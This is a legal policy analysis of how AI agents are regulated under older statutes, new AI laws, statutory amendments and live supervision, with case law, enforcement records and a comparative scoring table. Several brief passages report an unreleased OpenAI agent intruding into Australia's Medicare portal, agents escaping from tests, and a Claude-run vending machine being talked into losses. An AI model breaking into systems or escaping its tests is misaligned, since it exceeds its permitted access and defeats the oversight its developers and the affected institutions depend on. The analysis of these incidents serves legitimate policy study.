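An agency interpretation that a claimant relied on may no longer hold by the time she gets to court. The agency can withdraw it, as the CFPB did with its 2024 circular on hiring scores. A court can also reject it, which has become easier since *Loper Bright* (2024) ended forty years of deference to agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine. Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and must respect a power that Congress clearly gave it.

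*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) removed a different protection. A federal statute allows 60 days to challenge certain FCC orders in an appeals court, and many courts had concluded that trial judges were bound by any order that survived. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the fax law did not cover faxes received through online services, and the trial judge felt bound to follow that decision. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he should have interpreted the fax law himself.

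The FCC's reading had helped the defendant in that case, so the change can help claimants too. The FCC's requirement of written consent for marketing calls is more open to challenge than its ruling on AI voices, since the statute requires only "prior express consent". If courts drop the written requirement, the gym whose agent phones 4,000 former members might only need to show that they had once agreed orally.

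Under payment law, by contrast, a bank that follows the CFPB's official interpretation in good faith is protected from damages even if a court later rejects that interpretation. The traveller could therefore persuade a judge that the comment about lending a card to a relative does not fit software and still collect no damages from a bank that had relied on the comment.

European regulators' guidelines do not bind courts either. But once the Court of Justice interprets a provision, as it did when it held that Article 22 is a ban, only that court or new legislation can change that interpretation.

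### Getting an order that changes the agent

Compensation does not stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but European regulators can order a controller to change its processing, or can limit or ban that processing. The European Data Protection Board's *EDPB harmonises fining methodology and adopts final DSA-GDPR guidelines* confirms that a fine requires intent or negligence. An order requires neither, so a regulator can require an employer to fix an agent even if nobody could reasonably have foreseen its behaviour.

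Courts may suspend such orders for a long time. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) ordered TikTok to bring its handling of European users' data in China into line with the GDPR within six months or stop the transfers. TikTok argued that compliance would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. According to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ireland's High Court suspended the orders that November, on conditions that included giving users more information, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the regulator's appeal. A firm ordered to rebuild its agent could make a similar argument, but a firm ordered to switch off web search could not, because it can easily turn the feature back on.

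In the United States, public authorities are more likely to obtain such orders, because most courts hold that private claimants cannot get injunctions under the FCRA. The plaintiffs in *Kistler* also rely on California's unfair competition law, which does allow them. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how extensive an order under an old statute can be. Rite Aid's facial recognition software had wrongly flagged customers as suspected shoplifters. The order banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

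The FTC is in a weaker position when it seeks money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to get refunds in court authorises only injunctions. The FTC now generally has to either show that the company broke a specific rule or first go through its slower administrative process.

### Supervision before launch

These remedies all come after something has gone wrong. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also reviews products before companies release them, through a voluntary process that its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The paper reports that from 2021 to 2025 the Commission dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, and that most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

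Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with controllers by May 2026, and that generative AI made up 79% of that share. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervisors' decisions.

In February 2025, OpenAI told the Data Protection Commission that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. Supervisors read OpenAI's impact assessment, asked for a demonstration of the system's back end, and found that the information for users was too general. OpenAI rewrote its help page, added notices telling people to monitor the agent, and launched the agent in July. The changes the Commission lists concern what users are told and do not limit what the agent can do.

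Other reviews led to larger changes. LinkedIn reduced the range and age of the data it would use to train AI models and added filters to exclude sensitive material. The strongest evidence is the commitment several companies made by December 2026 not to train models on private messages accessed through agents. The Data Protection Commission obtained it before the training happened, when no claimant could have shown injury.

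The review supports the claim that supervision can prevent harm, but it cannot show how much, because the regulator is describing its own work and nobody knows what the companies would have done without supervision. The regulator also stresses that it has not approved LinkedIn's or Meta's training. Although participation is described as voluntary, the regulator started 200 of its 352 engagements with technology companies in 2025, and the companies started the rest. Reviewing products before launch does not cover everything a developer runs. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, for example, was an unreleased internal model.

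### The number of penalties so far

As of 5 December 2026, no public authority is known to have fined a company under these older statutes for something an AI agent chose to do by itself. GDPR fines since 2018 total about €6.11 billion, according to the law firm CMS (2026), but the action on AI described in Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* has concerned biometric identification, automated decisions, profiling, and the training and deployment of models. Air Canada paid damages for a chatbot's advice, but as compensation rather than a penalty. The first penalty may well come under newer law, since the European Commission is preparing AI Act cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

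This is partly because agents are new and cases are slow. The Google fine came more than six and a half years after the processing it concerned ended in February 2020. At that pace, a company whose agent broke the GDPR today would pay in the middle of 2033. Even then, the fine might not be final. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine, nearly five years after the regulator had imposed it, and sent the case back.

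## Choosing between adapting old statutes and passing AI laws

If a company might not pay until 2033 for something its agent does today, legislators have a reason to write new laws for AI. But new laws have been slow too. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for AI agents used in hiring won't apply until December 2027. Colorado passed a general AI statute the same year and repealed it before anyone had to comply with it. A fair comparison therefore sets the old statutes against AI laws as they have been passed and enforced, rather than against an ideal AI law.

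### Six tests

- **Coverage:** whether the law applies to what agents do, including agents that work for consumers and agents that developers test in-house.
- **Speed:** how soon it applies to a new kind of agent.
- **Certainty:** whether a firm can tell in advance what it must do.
- **Prevention:** whether it makes firms act before an agent harms someone.
- **Remedy:** whether the person harmed can get money, a correction or a new decision.
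- **Durability:** whether it survives changes in technology, in government and in the courts.

Some of these tests conflict. A rule requiring a yearly audit of every hiring tool provides certainty, but it quickly becomes outdated if the vendor changes the tool every month. A ban on misleading customers remains useful as technology changes, but it gives engineers little guidance. People will also weigh the tests differently, since a rejected applicant cares most about remedy and a vendor about certainty.

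### The case for existing law

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in April 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, has made a similar point about AI companies that ask for more regulation. According to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, she is concerned that they "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

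The most practical argument for adapting old statutes is that regulators can enforce them without waiting for new laws, as the FTC's suit against Air AI showed. Another is that general laws are neutral between technologies. Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, argued in 1996 that a course on internet law made no more sense than one on "the law of the horse". He thought the general rules on contracts, licences and injuries handled horse sales, racing and kicks better than a special code would.

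General laws also treat people and machines alike. A law that covers only AI might give applicants an explanation when an agent rejects them, but not when a tired recruiter does so after ten seconds. Such a law could push employers back towards careless human reviewers.

Kind's complaint also counts somewhat against her own side. If AI companies with large legal departments don't know which old laws apply to them, those laws are not giving clear notice. The old statutes are also less neutral than their defenders suggest. The Fair Credit Reporting Act depends on whether an outside firm supplied the information, and the payment rules depend on whether a "person" made the transfer. Their drafters had credit bureaus and stolen cards in mind, so these distinctions produce odd results for agents.

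### The case for AI laws

Advocates of AI laws point to duties that the older statutes mostly lack. Apart from their rules on personal data, the older statutes do little to require the firm that trained a model to test what the model might do as an agent, log its actions or report incidents.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the inquiry into the Medicare incident by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, argues that developers can see their models' capabilities and emerging risks better than anyone else, but the market rewards them for building quickly. Regulation should therefore create equally strong incentives for safety. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents that include misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents.

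A reporting deadline alone would have helped only a little in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, and a 72-hour deadline running from that date would have cut the 84-day delay by about 26 days. The rest of the delay arose because nobody had noticed the intrusion, so a reporting duty should be paired with a duty to monitor.

The AI laws already in force might not have covered the incident either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines those incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could cite that exclusion for an unreleased model, but the European Commission is preparing cases over agents that escaped from tests, so it evidently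 sees room to act.

### The EU AI Act and its delay

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk. For most other uses, it requires little more than telling people that they are dealing with AI. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act never mentions agents, but it defines an AI system broadly, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that agents meet every part of the definition.

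Hiring agents count as high-risk, and on paper the resulting duties fill several gaps in older law. The vendor must manage risks, test the agent and build it to record events automatically. The employer must keep those logs for at least six months, have a competent person oversee the agent, and suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the AI played. However, vendors of hiring tools generally do their own testing before release and assess their own compliance.

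The Act offers the traveller much less. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents qualify as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. When the traveller's assistant phones the inn, the owner should learn that an AI is calling, but the Act does not settle who pays for a $600 booking for the wrong weekend.

The same article argues that the Act rests on assumptions that don't hold for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it launches, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each firm has a distinct role. It illustrates this with a vending machine that Anthropic let its model Claude run in 2025. Claude found drinks that staff wanted and adjusted the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A version that had done much better in Anthropic's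 offices then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a PlayStation. Today's models are considerably better, but the legal point still holds. No single wrong answer caused the losses, so an accuracy test that marks answers one at a time could miss the problem.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That may be the right result, since an employer that can't trace how its hiring agent changed can't explain why it rejected an applicant. For agents whose changes can be traced, it is unclear when ordinary adaptation becomes a "substantial modification", which requires a fresh assessment. By early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents.

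In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) trace such problems to definitions. They compared eleven legal and policy frameworks and found that these cover AI systems that pose no special risk as agents but neglect the engineering choices that make agents dangerous. In their view, autonomy comes from the software around a model, not from the model's power, so they recommend that regulators focus on system prompts, permissions and the isolation of agents from other systems.

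That advice is good, but their criticism of the Act goes too far. They say that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable to its developer, yet they also say that its instructions and tools strictly bound what it can do. Both can be true, because a vendor may know that its hiring agent can open websites without knowing which ones it will open. Risk assessment under the Act requires only knowing what the agent can do.

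Reed and colleagues criticise the Act for specifying processes in such detail that a regulator can confirm a firm did its testing and paperwork without asking whether the agent became safer. They also argue that rigid requirements will suit some uses badly and miss risks that nobody foresaw in 2024.

These criticisms remain untested for hiring agents because the duties have not begun. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards for compliance were running late, and the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026. The duties will now apply to hiring and the other listed fields from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

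### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026. In April the AI company xAI challenged the Act, and a federal court paused enforcement. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

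The new statute, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments that the 2024 Act required. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the duties that replace them. These duties apply to decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limits and kinds of training data. Deployers must notify people before using the system. If the outcome is bad for someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review.

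*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) suggests that the biggest change for banks may be having to show customers the data behind a refusal. Under that rule, the freelance designer refused a loan would learn that the bank's agent had read a news story about her client, even if the bank gave irregular income as its reason.

The new Act suits the warehouse employer's hiring agent well. It applies even if the employer built the agent itself, in which case the Fair Credit Reporting Act would not apply. All 590 rejected applicants would get an explanation. If one in ten asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the recruiter would need about 20 hours, whereas spending five minutes on every file would take 49 hours. Some applicants who deserved a second look would not ask for one, but those with the best reason to complain probably would.

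Enforcement is the weak part. Applicants cannot sue under the Act, so they depend on the state's attorney general. Until 2030, a company has 60 days to fix a violation unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer could fill a job without sending the notices, send them after it is caught, and owe nothing.

The attorney general's office has also said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and that businesses cannot plan around it. The objection is reasonable, and applicants could make it too. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and a narrower test of when software has "materially influenced" a decision.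 The narrower test would hurt applicants more than the delay would, because employers could then argue that a decision fell outside the Act if a recruiter had merely glanced at the score.

Enforcement may not start on time. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the pause arising from xAI's lawsuit was still in place in early October. The state had not yet finished its rules either.

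PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's revision of its AI law as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. That seems fair as a description of the remedies, since an applicant can now get a human to reconsider a rejection. But the revision was a retreat on prevention, because deployers no longer have to look for discrimination before an agent starts rejecting people.

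### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of any AI hiring law. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

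The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose a retailer's agent advances 6% of men and 3% of women. The ratio is 0.5, below the 0.8 that US regulators treat as a warning sign, but the retailer complies with the city's law if it publishes the figure. A rejected woman would have to sue under discrimination law, where the audit would be useful evidence.

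In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Under New York City's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh everything equally is not covered by the law, and nobody can check that claim from its website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit could reflect either a breach or an exemption.

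The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

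Both studies suggest that the law's scope and enforcement failed before anyone could learn whether audits reduce bias. Agents would add another problem, because a vendor could replace the language model behind its agent in March and still satisfy the one-year rule with a January audit of the old system.

### Australia's change of course

Australia tried relying on existing law. In 2024 its government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI. In October 2025 the Treasury finished a review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law, and concluded that the law's broad principles suited AI products well and should be clarified rather than replaced. The review also raised the question of how to classify software that is not clearly either a good or a service. The government's National AI Plan, published that December, left out the guardrails and relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety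 Institute.

By 25 September 2026, after news that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) was reporting plans for AI laws from 2027. On 10 November the prime minister announced a dedicated regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it would enforce compulsory standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and report incidents quickly. The government has not yet set the penalties.

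The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Unlike the existing computer crime offence, the new one would not require proof that a person meant to break in, though prosecutors and companies would have to argue over which steps were reasonable.

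Australia is moving towards new law for the firms that build the most powerful AI models, while existing law continues to cover the firms that use them. The break-in at a government website exposed a gap in the rules for developers, and the planned standards apply to developers. Consumer law will still apply to a shop whose agent misleads a customer. The Treasury had asked whether consumer law protects people who buy AI products, and the break-in is not evidence on that question, so it does not show that adapting existing law failed.

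The new standards would have limited geographic reach. They would bind only companies that want Australian business, and OpenAI's researchers were not in Australia. The review reflects some awareness of this limit, since it recommends encouraging frontier firms to do research and training in Australia to gain leverage over them.

### Federal pre-emption in the United States

The federal government might override state AI laws, a risk that older statutes mostly avoid. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides them. The FTC proposed its policy on altered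 AI outputs in response to that order.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed each of these moves since that December. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law. This is mostly right, because an executive order cannot displace a state statute, and an agency can do so only if Congress gave it that power. Judges now decide for themselves whether Congress did. But the government can still persuade a court that a particular state law is unconstitutional, and a long lawsuit may be enough to stop a state from enforcing it.

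Congress could settle the matter but has not. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the draft covers laws on AI development. That wording seems to leave Colorado's duties on developers more open to pre-emption than its duties on employers. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to continue, though a federal standard is now more likely than before.

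Businesses are right to complain that AI laws vary by jurisdiction. When a vendor sells one hiring agent nationwide, the agent's score triggers Colorado's law if it plays more than a trivial part in the decision, but New York City's only if it outweighs every other factor. Whether California's rules apply depends on how the recruiter uses the score. Older statutes, such as insurance and recording laws, also conflict across jurisdictions, but companies have had decades to get used to them.

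### Live supervision and duties along the supply chain

Reed and colleagues think the basic tools of regulation still work but that regulators use them on the wrong firms and too late. They would extend the regulation of a firm to the developers and vendors that supply it. A regulator could do this indirectly by requiring regulated firms to obtain certain promises from suppliers, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already does for outsourcing. A bank's supplier must disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and open its premises and data to inspection. Suppliers now offer banks standard terms that meet these requirements.

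A regulator can also supervise suppliers directly. Since 2025 the British Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expect the main AI developers to become candidates. They admit that foreign governments may object, regulators may lack the expertise, and a developer could have to answer to many countries with contradictory rules. Their work received funding from Microsoft, a major AI supplier, though these proposals would add to suppliers' duties.

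For laws that require reasonable care, they suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. Courts could then hear evidence from people who do the job. Britain has adopted a similar standard for self-driving vehicles. The standard would not help the clothing shop, because a false deadline misleads customers even if human staff often make the same mistake.

An agent that is as accurate as people on average can also differ from them in whom it harms. Suppose three warehouses each have a recruiter who wrongly turns away one good applicant in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. A good applicant has less than a 1 in 100 chance of losing all three jobs through error. If all three warehouses license the same agent, which is as accurate as the recruiters but judges her the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Reed and colleagues warn of such correlated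 behaviour, mainly in financial markets, but their proposed standard doesn't address it. A regulator would have to test agents and people on the same files and compare which applicants each misjudges.

Their most ambitious proposal would replace retrospective checks with supervision while the agent runs. Reviewers would see logs and test results in real time and might have the power to suspend an agent. Since no human team could read that much, the supervision would almost certainly have to be automated. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for the Financial Conduct Authority, likewise recommended that the regulator develop its own AI agents for supervision.

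Live supervision would be the best protection against an agent that makes the same mistake 1,000 times before anyone complains. It suits banks and insurers, whose regulators can already demand records, but hiring has no such regulator. For the traveller's assistant, it could mean a government system reading records of private email, which would create a worse privacy problem than the one it solved. The supervisor might also miss the same mistakes as the agent if the regulator and the firm bought their models from the same company, since few companies make them.

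### Amending the old statutes

Legislatures can also amend the specific provision that fails. California did this when it barred health plans' AI tools from denying care on medical grounds. Colorado's new Act is a hybrid because it rewrites part of the state's Consumer Protection Act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Australia has amended its Privacy Act so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose their use of computer programs that make significant decisions about people or play a key part in them. The amendment doesn't let people demand a new decision.

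The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, is a more ambitious example. It treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defective agent can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses, which would help when logs are missing. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not purely financial loss. The traveller might therefore have a claim if the assistant wiped years of family photographs, but not if it only wasted $600.

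Similar small changes to statutes that judges already know could fix other gaps. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records for 25 months, and the same rule would suit employers that let software reject applicants. American payment law could specify who bears the loss when an AI assistant ignores its owner's instructions. The uniform state rule on mistakes made with a seller's electronic agent could extend to mistakes by the buyer's own agent, at least where cancelling the sale would cost the seller nothing.

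Amending a statute to improve it also creates an opportunity to weaken it. The EU's Digital Omnibus began as simplification but may end up allowing an employer with 40 applicants to let an agent reject them. Someone also has to find each gap, usually after it has hurt somebody, and amending one state's insurance code leaves the other 49 states' codes unchanged.

### Scoring the approaches

The marks below are judgements on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Adding them up would hide that an applicant, a vendor and a regulator want different things. The marks for AI laws reflect how the laws have worked so far, so they would rise if the EU's hiring duties began on time and were enforced. Live supervision, which includes duties on suppliers, is still mostly a proposal.

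| Test | Adapting old statutes | Passing AI laws | Amending old statutes | Live supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3: reaches most company agents, but misses developers' internal tests and many assistants' mistakes | 3: reaches developers and hiring agents, but does little about consumers' agents | 4: can close a known gap exactly, one statute at a time | 2: suits banks and insurers, but most other fields have no supervisor |
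| Speed | 4: applies at once, though rulings take years | 2: the EU's hiring duties start more than three years after its Act took effect | 3: a short bill can pass quickly, once someone has found the gap | 1: needs new powers, expert staff and software that regulators have yet to build |
| Certainty | 2: firms often learn what a broad standard means when an authority sues | 3: lists specific duties, but standards and rules arrive late | 4: changes one rule and keeps decades of case law | 2: expectations would shift with each agent, though firms would hear of problems early |
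| Prevention | 2: mostly acts after harm, apart from impact assessments and a few early reviews | 3: can require tests, logs and incident reports, but New York barely enforced its audits | 3: can add duties to keep logs or involve a clinician, but rarely requires testing | 4: could stop a faulty agent while it runs |
| Remedy | 3: offers damages and corrections, which many people cannot prove they are owed | 2: Colorado offers a fresh human review, but neither its Act nor the EU's provides damages | 4: can attach new duties to rights to sue that already exist | 1: corrects systems without compensating anyone |
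| Durability | 4: broad wording lasts and past pre-emption plans spared general laws, though agencies change their readings | 2: Colorado replaced its Act within two years, and Congress may override others | 3: inherits the old statute's standing, but reopening it can weaken it | 3: can adapt as agents change, but depends on budgets and foreign cooperation |
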